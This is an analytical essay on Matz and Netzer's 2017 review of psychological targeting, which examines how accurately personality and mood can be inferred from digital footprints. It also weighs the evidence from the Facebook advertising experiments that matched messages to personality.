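# Matz and Netzer's 2017 review "Using Big Data as a Window into Consumers' Psychology"

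## What the review argues

In *Using Big Data as a Window into Consumers' Psychology* (2017), a six-page review, Sandra Matz and Oded Netzer argue that a firm can infer customers' lasting character and passing moods from the records they leave when they use a phone, a bank card or a website. They also argue that marketing fitted to both works better. They think customers can gain from this too, and propose that firms do it only with customers' agreement.

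The review came out in December 2017 in volume 18 of *Current Opinion in Behavioral Sciences*. The journal invites specialists to write short surveys of the past two to five years' work and to point out especially significant papers, so ten of the review's 62 references carry a note of a few lines. The volume was a special issue on "big data", meaning data sets of great size, variety and speed. In the opening *Editorial overview* (2017), Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, explains that contributors were asked to consider both promises and challenges. The volume predates the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had collected data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent.

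Matz and Netzer came to the subject from different fields. Matz wrote as a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), she finished her doctorate there in June 2017, with the thesis *Psychological Fit in Consumption*, and became an assistant professor at Columbia Business School the next month. Netzer had taught at Columbia since 2004. Netzer (2026) lists a Stanford doctorate in marketing, a much-honoured statistical model of how customers' relationships with a firm change over time, and a 2012 paper that mapped competition between products by mining the text of online discussions.

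The review is partly a report from inside one research circle. In *How Intrusive Algorithms Can Become Valuable Allies*, Matz recalls meeting Kosinski and David Stillwell at Cambridge in 2011. The two had built myPersonality, a Facebook app through which more than seven million people took a personality test, and had invited users to share their profile data for research. Kosinski co-wrote five of the nine works that the review cites for the claim that personal traits show up in online behaviour, and Netzer co-wrote a sixth, though these connections don't make the claim wrong.

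### Predicting the customer and understanding the customer

Matz and Netzer begin by complaining that marketers had seldom used large data sets to understand the attitudes and emotions behind a purchase. Marketers had mostly used them to estimate preferences, predict the next purchase, aim advertisements, track what people think of brands and map the competition. The review borrows a distinction from a 2001 article by Davenport, Harris and Kohli: firms with vast records may "know more about their customers" and still not "know the customers themselves". A retailer might predict quite reliably that someone who bought running shoes will soon want socks, but have no idea whether that person runs to win races or to calm down.

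Firms traditionally learned about consumers' psychology by observing them or by asking them questions in surveys, focus groups and interviews. In the Personal Touch programme of the American department store Nordstrom, personal shoppers took notes on customers' tastes and lifestyles over the telephone, face to face and on the shop floor. Matz and Netzer grant that these methods produce valuable knowledge, but object that they are expensive and slow, and depend on people's answers, which are open to well-known biases. Even willing customers struggle to recall four weeks of purchases, or exactly how it felt to buy something.

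Digital records accumulate as people go about their day. A firm can see which products a visitor to its online shop looked at and how long they took to decide, much as a shop assistant might. It can also use public forums and product reviews as very large focus groups without having to convene them. By combining a person's social media profile with their phone logs, location data and card spending, a firm can reconstruct fairly accurately what they did, when and with whom.

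This comparison is rather one-sided. Matz and Netzer list the faults of surveys but hardly any faults of passive records, such as that some people are missing from them and that many users carefully curate their profiles. The new method also still relies on surveys. The personality scores in the myPersonality data came from a questionnaire, so a model trained on those data inherits any errors people made in describing themselves.

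### Footprints, traits, states and matching

A *digital footprint* is a record left by ordinary digital activity, such as a Facebook Like, a search, a card payment, a playlist, or a phone's location. Matz and Netzer want to infer two kinds of thing from these footprints.

A *psychological trait* is a fairly stable tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way, which differs from person to person. The standard description of personality traits is the *Big Five*: openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (self-discipline and order), extraversion (sociability and a taste for stimulation), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). The body of the review never names the Big Five, although its examples feature "extroverted", "open-minded" and "neurotic" consumers. Its notion of a trait is also wider and includes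 how much people enjoy effortful thinking, whether they think analytically or emotionally, and even their IQ and political orientation.

A *psychological state* is a passing mood, emotion or attitude, which varies within one person over time. As an example, Matz told Columbia Business School for a January 2020 article that the same person is probably less extraverted at home than at a party with friends.

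*Message matching* means fitting the content or style of a message to a trait or state of the person who receives it. The review's example is a clothing advertisement for an extraverted, open-minded consumer: "Stand out from the crowd and feel unique with our latest spring collection". Matz and Netzer suggest that this wording might make such a consumer feel better about the brand and more inclined to buy. They say the brand could also achieve this by specialising in flashy and unusual clothes. Because that approach changes the product and not just the wording, an extravert who buys the clothes may simply like them, regardless of how they are advertised.

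Marketers already believed in matching advertising to consumers' traits but, according to the review, had no way to observe those traits. A mobile phone company with an extraverted brand could do little more than buy time around television programmes that managers believed, from guesswork or questionnaires, had more extraverts in the audience. Everyone else watching saw the advertisement too. The review says that companies could now infer traits from people's digital footprints, and calls this a potential "game changer".

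The whole procedure is now called *psychological targeting*. *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting* (Matz, Appel and Kosinski, 2020) defines it as extracting people's psychological profiles from their digital footprints in order to influence their attitudes, emotions or behaviour at scale. Columbia has credited Matz with coining the term, yet it occurs just once in the body of the 2017 review, in the passage on ethics. Elsewhere she and Netzer write of "psychographic" marketing and targeting, or of "psychologically-personalized" marketing. The newer term soon took hold. The review cites a working paper by Matz, Kosinski, Gideon Nave and Stillwell with "personality-matching" in its title, but by November 2017 the published study had "psychological targeting" there instead. Cambridge Judge Business School used the same term when it presented the work to the public in *How effective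 is psychological targeting in advertising?* (2017). *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), a more recent paper on AI-written messages, refers to message matching as "personalized persuasion".

### The argument in six premises

Matz and Netzer do not number their steps, but the argument comes apart into six:

1. Records of everyday behaviour are plentiful and cost firms little or nothing.
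2. Firms can infer people's traits from these records.
3. Firms can infer people's states from them as well, close to real time.
4. Marketing that matches a person's traits and states changes what that person does.
5. This can serve consumers as well as firms.
6. If people opt in, can see what is happening and control their own data, the practice remains acceptable, and it also pays.

The support for these claims varies a good deal. To show that records are abundant, Matz and Netzer list sources and refer readers to a longer survey of marketing data by Wedel and Kannan. "Little or no cost" fits public posts better than card payments or phone logs, which banks and network operators hold. The review does not discuss how a retailer would obtain those records.

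The claims about inferring traits and states rest on published studies, most of which test prediction and are not experiments. Researchers typically take people whose personality or mood they already know, usually from a questionnaire, and check whether a model can infer it from behaviour alone. The trait studies are large. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Likes of more than 58,000 Facebook users, and Park and colleagues used the status updates of more than 70,000. The mood study that the review singles out, by LiKamWa and colleagues, followed 32 smartphone users for two months.

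Matz and Netzer cite experiments to support the claim that psychological matching changes behaviour. Hauser, Urban, Liberali and Braun (2009) inferred the thinking styles of 835 customers of the British telecoms company BT from their clicks. Matz and Netzer report that adapting a website's look and feel to those styles can raise sales by up to 20%, the only figure the review gives for the effect of psychological matching. The other main support is a working paper by Matz and her colleagues on Facebook advertising. The review reports "significantly" more clicks and conversions (actions an advertiser wants after a view or click, such as purchases) but doesn't give the size of the increase.

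The support is weaker for psychological states. The review cites recommendation systems that suggested music, films and images better once they took emotion into account, but suggesting a song that suits someone's mood is fairly different from selling them a product such as a coat.

No experiment has tested traits and states together. The review only conjectures that extraverts might respond more to a matched advertisement in an extraverted situation, because it reinforces their nature, or in an introverted one, because it deprives them of stimulation. An advertiser cannot use a theory that allows both to decide when to show the advertisement. By 2020 Matz leaned towards the first possibility, telling Columbia Business School that an extraverted situation "might be the best time to approach me", but she still had no test to cite.

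Matz and Netzer use both research and illustration to argue that consumers can benefit. They cite work on choice overload (too many options can put people off choosing), a study by Matz and others linking happiness to spending that fits one's personality, and evidence that tailored health messages change behaviour. This research is relevant, but none of it tested a firm that inferred customers' profiles from their digital footprints and then chose what to show them. The most striking benefit in the review, advertisements that guide highly neurotic people with early signs of depression towards help, is hypothetical.

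One randomised field experiment supports the last premise. In it, Catherine Tucker (2014) found that people with more control over their personal information were more likely to click on personalised advertisements. The companion claim, that privacy concerns make personalised advertising less effective, has weaker support. The review cites Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) for it, but *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* examined the effect of European Union privacy law rather than privacy concerns, using 9,596 banner campaigns and the responses of 3.3 million survey takers. The law limited the data that advertisers could collect, and advertisements became less effective, especially on general sites such as news sites, where Goldfarb and Tucker note that targeting without data is particularly hard. An advertiser could well take that as a reason to resist privacy rules. Neither study tested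 whether people would opt in to psychological profiling.

### The research it calls for

Matz and Netzer are fairly open about how much remained to be done. They want researchers to test matching in different domains (retail, charitable giving, political campaigning) and through different channels (social media, email, physical shops). They also want tests of characteristics other than personality, such as thinking style and motivation, and of outcomes other than clicks, including purchases and whether customers stay long term. They list political campaigning without further comment.

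The review also discusses the interaction between traits and states, using the example of the extravert to show how little was known about it. Its most ambitious idea is real-time adjustment, which it compares to the film *Minority Report*, where billboards change to suit the emotional state of passers-by. Headphones might read a listener's heart rate and pick the next song. A website might change its colours in response to a facial expression, and a travel service might recommend a sight based on a visitor's personality and current level of activity. In a July 2018 Columbia press release about the review, carried by Datanami as *Columbia Business School Researchers Argue Future of Big Data…* (2018), Matz and Netzer said they expected single, comprehensive consumer profiles to produce campaigns of this kind within 10 to 15 years.

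### The cautions

Matz and Netzer warn that a firm could exploit weaknesses in a person's character, for example by showing casino advertisements to people prone to addiction or keeping insurance advertisements from them. They mention criticism of Facebook for analysing teenagers' emotional states, and the case of Target, an American retailer that promoted baby equipment to a pregnant teenager whose parents did not yet know. They also cite a 2010 survey of American internet users in which 64% found personalised advertising intrusive and fewer than 20% preferred it. They do not expect inferences about intimate traits and states to ease these worries at all, and they propose an opt-in as the solution.

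The review contains few methodological cautions, and they are scattered. Text, images, audio and video require analytical techniques that most consumer researchers have not learned. Traits explain only part of what consumers do, because situations matter too. States are so fleeting that capturing one in real time is harder than measuring a trait. Even these cautions mostly set up the next step of the argument. The limits of traits introduce the section on states, and the difficulty of capturing states introduces the sensors and software that are supposed to do it.

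The review repeatedly calls predictions accurate but never gives an accuracy figure. It also does not discuss how often a profile would be wrong about a particular person, or whether findings from Facebook volunteers hold for other people. This may be partly because the review is only six pages long and the special issue has separate articles on big-data methods and on the trade-offs of big-data research, according to the contents list kept by KB, the Dutch national library. The review's most pointed technical warning is outside the main text, in the note on a meta-analysis by D'Mello and Kory. They examined 90 systems for detecting emotion and found them substantially less accurate on natural emotions than on acted ones.

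## Inferring traits and states from behaviour

Matz and Netzer's argument depends on firms being able to infer both traits and states from behaviour. The evidence on traits is extensive and fairly consistent, but it shows that these inferences are only modestly accurate. The evidence on moods is much more limited.

### From Likes to a personality score

To build a trait model, researchers recruit volunteers who fill in a personality questionnaire and share their Likes or posts. They treat each Like or word as a variable and use a statistical procedure to find which variables go with high or low scores. They then predict the scores of people whose data they did not use in that step, and correlate the predictions with those people's questionnaire results. A correlation of 0 means the predictions are useless, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly with the measured scores.

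In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) inferred traits from the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American users, who had 170 Likes each on average. They made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a user had liked something. Nearly all the cells were empty, so they condensed the columns into 100 using singular-value decomposition, which merges columns that tend to go together. They then used regression to estimate each trait from those 100 numbers. The predictions correlated with measured openness at 0.43, with extraversion at 0.40, and with the other three Big Five traits at 0.30 or lower. The correlation for intelligence was 0.39, but only 1,350 users had taken the test.

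The paper's most quoted results concern either-or attributes, and they are easy to misread. Kosinski and colleagues write that the model correctly tells Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. This figure is an AUC (area under the curve), which means that, given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model can tell which is which 85% of the time. It is not the share of users, or customers, that the model would label correctly when classifying them one at a time.

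Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, predicted personality from words instead of Likes. They built their model on 66,732 Facebook users and tested it on 4,824 others. Every user had written at least 1,000 words of status updates. From these updates the team extracted 51,060 variables, made up of words, two- and three-word phrases, emoticons and 2,000 automatically detected topics, and then cut that number to a tenth. The model's ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.38 on average, ranging from 0.35 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.43 for openness. Its ratings of different traits were also more strongly correlated with one another than the questionnaire scores were.

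The review cites a study in which Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer's judgements of personality with those made by people. According to the University of Cambridge press release *Facebook's Infection*, 86,220 volunteers took a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook Likes, and friends or relatives of some of them filled in a 10-item version about them. The computer needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

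One of the paper's peer reviewers later discussed the size of the computer's advantage in Hogan Assessments' *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?* (Hogan sells personality tests, so it has a stake in the answer). The computer's judgments correlated with people's self-ratings at about 0.56 and the human judges' at about 0.49, a real but small difference. The computer and the human judges also picked up largely different things, since each still predicted self-ratings well after controlling for the other.

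The comparison also favoured the computer, because it had learned from questionnaires how people describe themselves and accuracy was measured against such self-descriptions. If a man calls himself considerate and his wife disagrees, her judgement is counted as wrong even if she is right.

In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) studied whether the text of loan requests on an online crowdfunding platform could help predict default. They analysed more than 120,000 requests, according to the University of Delaware, where Herzenstein works. The text improved predictions of who would repay, even after accounting for the usual financial and demographic information. The gain was roughly one to two percentage points of AUC over a strong credit-bureau model, according to *NLP and Text Data in Credit*, an online guide. A gain of that size could be worth a good deal to a lender.

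The loan study has the advantage of an objective outcome, whether the borrower repaid. But Matz and Netzer list it among demonstrations that researchers can "accurately infer personal traits", although the study tested how well its model predicted repayment, not personality. Its claim that borrowers leave traces of their personality in the text is an interpretation of the words that predicted default.

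### What "accurately predicted" means

Later research has mostly confirmed these numbers. Azucar and colleagues pooled studies of social media footprints and found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait. Marengo and Montag (2020) found about 0.3 overall. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports both results. Outside Facebook, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) trained a neural language model on the comments of 1,105 members of fiction-writing communities on Reddit. Their paper, *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, reports an average correlation of 0.33 for users held out of training.

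| Trait | Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | Facebook posts (Park and colleagues) | Various footprints (Azucar and colleagues) | Reddit comments (Simchon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 or lower | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 or lower | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 or lower | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

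So 0.4 is near the top of what researchers usually get. To see what it is worth, suppose that predicted and measured extraversion correlate at 0.4 and that both follow a normal curve. The chance that a person whom the model places in the more extraverted half really belongs there is

1/2 + arcsin(0.4)/π ≈ 0.63.

By the same formula, the computer in Youyou's study would be right about 69% of the time and the human judges about 66%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation between people (0.4 squared) and narrows the margin of error around any one person's score by only about 8%.

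This can still be useful to an advertiser. Out of a million people, the model would place 500,000 in the extraverted half, and about 315,000 of them would belong there, 65,000 more than if the advertiser had picked at random. Mistakes do little harm, since a misjudged introvert just sees an advertisement meant for someone else. The advertiser can also concentrate on the extremes. Among the 10% of people with the highest predicted extraversion, about 77% would be more extraverted than average.

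But only about a quarter of that group would actually be among the most extraverted tenth. The same problem affects the review's idea of using advertisements to steer highly neurotic people towards help. With Park and colleagues' correlation of 0.35 for neuroticism, roughly three-quarters of the people flagged as the most neurotic tenth would not belong in it, and the system would miss just as many who did. An employer or insurer who judged individuals this way would be wrong about many of them.

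These correlations probably understate how well the models track the traits themselves, because the questionnaires are imperfect too. Kosinski and colleagues used a 20-item test, and people who took it twice got openness scores that correlated at 0.50. They conclude that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test itself, though this is partly because the test was unreliable. The standard correction for that unreliability would raise their correlation of 0.43 for openness to about 0.6. Similarly, Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.41 among people who had taken a 100-item test and 0.34 among those who had taken a 20-item one.

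The review leaves open how much digital footprints add to what advertisers already know. Likes predicted age with a correlation of 0.75, far better than any personality trait. Age and gender are related to personality, so a model may predict personality partly by inferring them. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, measured what footprints add when predicting income. In a sample of 2,623 Americans, adding Likes and status updates to socio-demographic facts explained a further 6 to 16 percentage points of the differences in income. A similar comparison for personality would have strengthened the review.

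The review also moves from Likes and blogs to playlists, searches and card payments as if these digital footprints were much alike. Simchon and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They tried to predict each user's personality from a single story the user had read and commented on favourably, rather than from the user's own comments. Across 939 users with real test scores, the average correlation between predictions and scores was 0.05. A year of browsing would surely do better than one story, but people's reading seems to reveal less about them than their writing does.

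### Models that go out of date

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), the published version of their Facebook advertising study, acknowledges two limits that the review leaves out.

The meaning of a digital footprint can change over time. Liking the fantasy series "Game of Thrones" may have been a good sign of introversion when it started in 2011, and a poorer one once the show became widely popular. As a rule of thumb, Matz and colleagues suggest that the more obvious a link is, the more likely it is to last. Liking "Socializing" should continue to indicate extraversion. The link between liking "Curly Fries" and high intelligence, one of the best-known findings in Kosinski and colleagues' paper, should be among the first to disappear. However, few users like pages that clearly reveal the attribute being predicted,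 so the models have to rely on popular pages that are less informative.

The remedy is to retrain the model regularly, which requires new questionnaire responses from thousands of people. myPersonality, the Facebook app behind most of these studies, stopped running in 2012. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* that its data stopped being distributed around 2018 because of privacy concerns, although a small subset is still online.

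Written footprints are now subject to a more drastic kind of drift, because people can have a chatbot write for them. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* examines this for loan applications. It takes old requests from Prosper, an American lending platform, rewrites them with ChatGPT as borrowers might, and estimates how lending would change. A lender who had learned to spot risky borrowers by their wording would be judging the chatbot's wording instead.

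The other limit is that the models depend on questionnaires. Matz and colleagues mention social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. If some people exaggerate how organised they are, a model will partly learn which Likes go with exaggerating. More data cannot correct this, because new volunteers fill in the same kind of questionnaire.

### Language models as judges of personality

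A firm can now infer personality without first collecting thousands of questionnaires. It can give a large language model such as GPT-4 a person's posts, or let the model chat with them, and ask for a personality score. Inference has become cheaper and easier, but it is less clear that it has become more accurate.

In a 2024 study, Heinrich Peters, Matz and a colleague had GPT-4 hold open-ended interviews with people about their personality. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, report that GPT-4's ratings correlated with standard measures at up to 0.443. Kosinski and colleagues got about the same correlation for openness from Likes alone, whereas GPT-4 could ask people any question. An interview is also closer to a questionnaire than to a digital footprint, because people answer questions about themselves. Li and colleagues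 conclude that language models can assist with psychological measurement under controlled conditions but cannot yet replace validated tests where much is at stake.

Di Cursi and colleagues ran a stricter test. They took 125 myPersonality users with at least 25 posts each and asked four language models to fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each user would. They then repeated the task without showing the models any posts, because a model that can infer personality from posts should do clearly better with them.

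Reading users' posts improved the models' estimates in some cases, such as GPT-4's estimates of agreeableness, but not consistently. On openness, where scores run from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 points with the posts and 0.58 without them. Gemma, a small open model from Google, was off by 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without. GPT-4 missed by only about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users, but by about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 on openness, so a model can look accurate on average by assuming that everyone is rather open-minded.

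This is a small study of old models. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other three are small, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better. The users had also written only 867 words each on average, less than the minimum Park and colleagues required. But any firm selling personality scores should still have to show that its scores are more accurate than those produced without any posts, and a plausible description of a customer is not enough to show this.

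### Inferring a mood

Facebook Likes are a poor guide to how somebody feels today. Kosinski and colleagues' predictions of life satisfaction from Likes had a correlation of only 0.17 with questionnaire scores. They thought this might be because the questionnaire picks up passing moods, while Likes accumulate over a long period. Measuring moods requires data that change faster, and the review's main example is data from smartphones.

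For *MoodScope* (2013), LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues collected phone logs and mood diaries from 32 people for two months. They found that records of communication and app use could predict a user's average mood for the day. *MoodScope* reports 93% accuracy, but only after two months of training. *MoodPupilar* (2024), a later paper on mood sensing, gives the same study's accuracy as up to 67%, which is probably closer to the system's accuracy before it has learned a particular user's habits. The lower figure is the relevant one for a retailer, which has no mood diaries from its customers. The system also predicts a daily average rather than the real-time mood that the review describes.

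Matz and Netzer write that mood and emotions "have been successfully predicted" from language, video, wearable devices, phones and even the weather. Some of the support they cite is weaker than it looks. For spoken and written language, they cite a 2000 paper on FEELTRACE, a tool that makes no predictions and that human observers use to record the emotion they perceive in someone else.

Matz and Netzer's note on D'Mello and Kory's meta-analysis of 90 emotion-detection systems is less encouraging than their main text. They report that accuracy was lower for natural emotions than for acted ones, and that most of the systems relied on person-dependent models, which are tuned to particular individuals. Combining several signals, usually sound and video, was consistently better than using one, though. The billboard in *Minority Report* would have to detect emotions from the natural expressions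 of strangers, which is about the hardest version of the task.

Later results on mood sensing vary widely. *MoodPupilar* lists several. Kang and colleagues combined phones with wearable devices and scored about 0.54, on a measure where 1 is perfect, for both valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how energised the person is). Jacob and colleagues reached 0.897 on the same measure using phones' motion sensors. An extensive study by Meegahapola and colleagues tried to separate high from low valence and achieved an AUC of 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50.

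Language models have not obviously solved the problem either. Džubur and Pejović logged the text on 12 people's phone screens for two weeks, collecting more than 650,000 entries, and occasionally asked the participants how they felt. The language models they tried had limited success in predicting the answers. A study of 12 people proves little, but this one does not support the review's optimism.

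### Putting traits and states together

The review suggests that firms combine information about traits and states. This rests on a sensible idea from personality psychology, that situations affect how a trait shows itself. But in the review's example of an extravert, a matched advertisement could work better in either an extraverted or an introverted situation. There could also be no difference, since the two effects could cancel out, so the review leaves the question open and doesn't predict any particular result.

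To make a prediction, Matz and Netzer would have had to say when each effect is stronger. Perhaps a lively party makes an extravert more receptive, while a long day alone, unlike a quiet half-hour, creates a craving for company. A researcher could then show matched and unmatched advertisements to extraverts and introverts in both settings and check whether the advantage of matching grew or shrank as predicted. The review is more useful on mood alone. It cites evidence that people in a good mood rely more on mental shortcuts and judge products more favourably, so an advertiser can at least predict the direction of the effect, even without knowing anyone's personality.

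The example also treats a situation as a state. A phone's location may show that someone is at a party, but not whether they are enjoying it. An extravert who is tired and wants to go home is in an extraverted situation but not an extraverted state. A firm that wanted to match both trait and state would have to infer both, and could get either wrong. If it placed people in the right half on extraversion 63% of the time and identified their current state correctly two times in three, and the mistakes were unrelated, it would get both right for about 42% of its customers, compared with 25% by guessing.

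## Does matching a message to personality change behaviour?

A correct profile is useful to a marketer only if a message that fits it changes what people do. The review has two main pieces of evidence that this happens. The first is a 20% sales gain for BT's website, but that figure is a projection. The second is Matz's Facebook campaigns, which recorded extra purchases, though it is unclear how many came from matching.

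### The adaptive website

Hauser, Urban and colleagues (2009), in *Website Morphing*, built an experimental site for selling BT's broadband plans that adapted to visitors' cognitive style, meaning their preferred way of gathering and weighing information. They sorted visitors into 16 types using four either-or distinctions, such as impulsive or deliberative, and made eight versions of the site by varying three features. One version compared plans on ten characteristics and added a bar chart, while another compared them on only four and let visitors listen to a "typical user".

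The system records a visitor's first ten or so clicks, uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely the visitor is to belong to each type, and then switches once to the most promising version. It keeps two numbers, α and β, for each pairing of type and version. In the simplest case, where the visitor's type is known, a purchase adds 1 to α and a visit without a purchase adds 1 to β, so the estimated chance of a purchase is α/(α + β). The system sometimes picks a version with a lower estimate, because a version that few people have seen may be much better than estimated. Trying it loses a few sales now but may bring in more later.

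The gain that Matz and Netzer report is a projection, not an observed rise in sales. Hauser and colleagues calculated that purchase intentions could rise by almost 20%, using data from the 835 respondents who supplied the system's starting values. Their estimate of about $80 million in additional revenue assumes that BT would adopt the system throughout.

The projected gain with perfect knowledge of everyone's cognitive style was 21%, hardly more than with styles guessed from clicks. This supports the review, since it suggests that rough inferences may be good enough. But the site changed how much information people got and in what form. Giving detail to visitors who want it serves them better, but that is little evidence on whether an extraverted slogan sells clothes to extraverts.

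### Three Facebook campaigns

The 2017 Facebook study comes much closer to testing the claim. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people associated with particular Likes. Matz and colleagues therefore used the myPersonality data to look up the average personality of the people who had liked each page. People who liked "Making People Laugh", for instance, were more extraverted on average, and those who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" were more introverted.

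The advertising tool could not require two Likes at once, so people were put in an audience on the basis of a single Like, which is a crude measure of personality. People who liked the introverted pages scored on average only 0.20 standard deviations below the mean for extraversion. If their scores followed a normal curve with the usual spread, about 42% of them were more extraverted than average. Matz and colleagues argue that fuller profiles would work better, so their results are conservative.

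For a week, the first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts. In the examples printed by The Psychologist, the tagline for extraverts was "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are" and the tagline for introverts was "Beauty doesn't have to shout". The extraverted and introverted audiences each received both kinds of advertisement.

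Of the 1,576,505 people who saw a matched advertisement, 238 bought something, compared with 152 of the 1,553,488 who saw a mismatched one. That is 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people against 9.8, a ratio of 1.54, or about one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. The effect on any one person was tiny, but it mattered commercially because matched advertisements cost about £8 per purchase and mismatched ones about £12.70.

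In both groups 0.33% of people clicked, but there were 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks on matched advertisements and 3.0 per 100 on mismatched ones. The difference in purchases therefore seems to have arisen after the click. Matched advertisements may make people more ready to buy once they reach the shop, or they may attract clicks from people who were already more likely to buy.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app to 84,176 Americans, with advertisements written for people high or low in openness. Advertisements that matched the viewer's openness got about 1.4 times as many clicks per person and 1.3 times as many installations as mismatched ones.

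The third campaign promoted a bubble-shooter game to 534,250 people associated with similar games. The myPersonality data suggested that this audience was rather introverted. The company's usual text began "Ready? FIRE!" and the tailored text began "Phew! Hard day?" The tailored text got 1.3 times as many clicks per person and 1.15 times as many installations.

### Better targeting or better advertisements?

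The results of the first two campaigns are less clear-cut when broken down by audience. The figures below are purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the counts that Matz and colleagues report.

| Campaign | Audience | Matched ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | Extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
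| Crossword app (installations) | Low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app (installations) | High openness | 478 | 537 |

Most of the effect in the beauty campaign came from introverts. Extraverts made 117 purchases after seeing matched advertisements and 90 after seeing mismatched ones, a gap that would turn up about one time in ten even if both kinds worked equally well. In the crossword campaign, people high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advertisement, though the difference was not statistically significant.

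Byron Sharp, a marketing scientist, and his colleagues objected that the campaigns showed the value of better advertisements, not better targeting. *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, an article from Sharp's institute, points out that the advertisement with the highest click rate was designed for extraverts but opened by more introverts. This is correct, but the same combination also produced the fewest purchases, 62, so the click rate is a poor argument against an effect on buying.

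The crossed design provides an answer to Sharp. An advertisement that was simply better should do better with both audiences, and neither advertisement in the beauty campaign did. But in the crossword campaign, the low-openness advertisement did at least as well as the other one with both audiences, so the company could have shown it to everyone without getting worse results. The game campaign had only one audience, so the main comparison cannot show whether the tailored text suited introverts or was just more appealing. Matz and colleagues offer supplementary evidence that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

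The headline ratio of 1.54 is also a problem because it compares the right advertisement with one designed for the opposite kind of person, which no sensible marketer would use on purpose. The realistic alternative to matching is to show everyone the better of the two. Showing the introverted advertisements to both audiences produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, against 15.1 with matching. Matching therefore gained about 11%, or one extra purchase for about every 66,000 people, and that gain depends entirely on the uncertain difference among extraverts. This comparison is a little unfair to matching, since the retailer could not have known beforehand which advertisements would do better, but it could have found out with an ordinary trial, without profiling anyone.

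### Who sees which advertisement

In a 2018 letter to the journal, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson questioned whether the campaigns were proper experiments. Matz and her colleagues had not randomly assigned people to advertisements, Facebook's software had optimised who saw them, and the groups differed in age. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agreed that such optimisation can threaten field studies in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. They had already found in the original study that the effects in the first two campaigns held after controlling for age.

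Researchers now call the underlying problem *divergent delivery*. A platform shows different advertisements to different kinds of people, so comparing the advertisements also compares the audiences. Platforms do this because it is profitable. They auction each advertising space, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid and the platform's estimate of how likely the viewer is to respond to the advertisement.

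Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain the consequences with a landscaper who tests one advertisement about beautiful gardens and another about saving water. To use invented numbers, suppose 2.0% of keen gardeners respond to the beauty advertisement and 1.8% to the water one, while the figures for everyone else are 0.5% and 0.4%. If keen gardeners make up 20% of the people who see the beauty advertisement and 60% of those who see the water one, the overall response rates are 0.8% and 1.24%. The water advertisement looks more than 50% better, even though it does worse with both groups. The landscaper cannot correct for this, because the platform reports results only for broad groups such as age and gender.

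Randomly deciding who is eligible for each advertisement does not solve the problem, because the platform still chooses which eligible people see it. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how common this problem is on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Most of them work for Meta, but they also include Gordon, one of the 2018 critics. They examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers compare versions of a campaign, and checked whether the people who saw each version differed on 86 characteristics. In 22% of the comparisons, the gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

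They found practically no imbalance in 3,204 "Lift" tests, where the figure was 0.16%. A Lift test compares people who can see a campaign with a random control group who cannot. Both groups go through the same selection, so the test gives a sound estimate of an advertisement's effect on the people the platform picks for it. The test alone does not show whether matching works, because the platform may pick different people for a matched and a mismatched advertisement.

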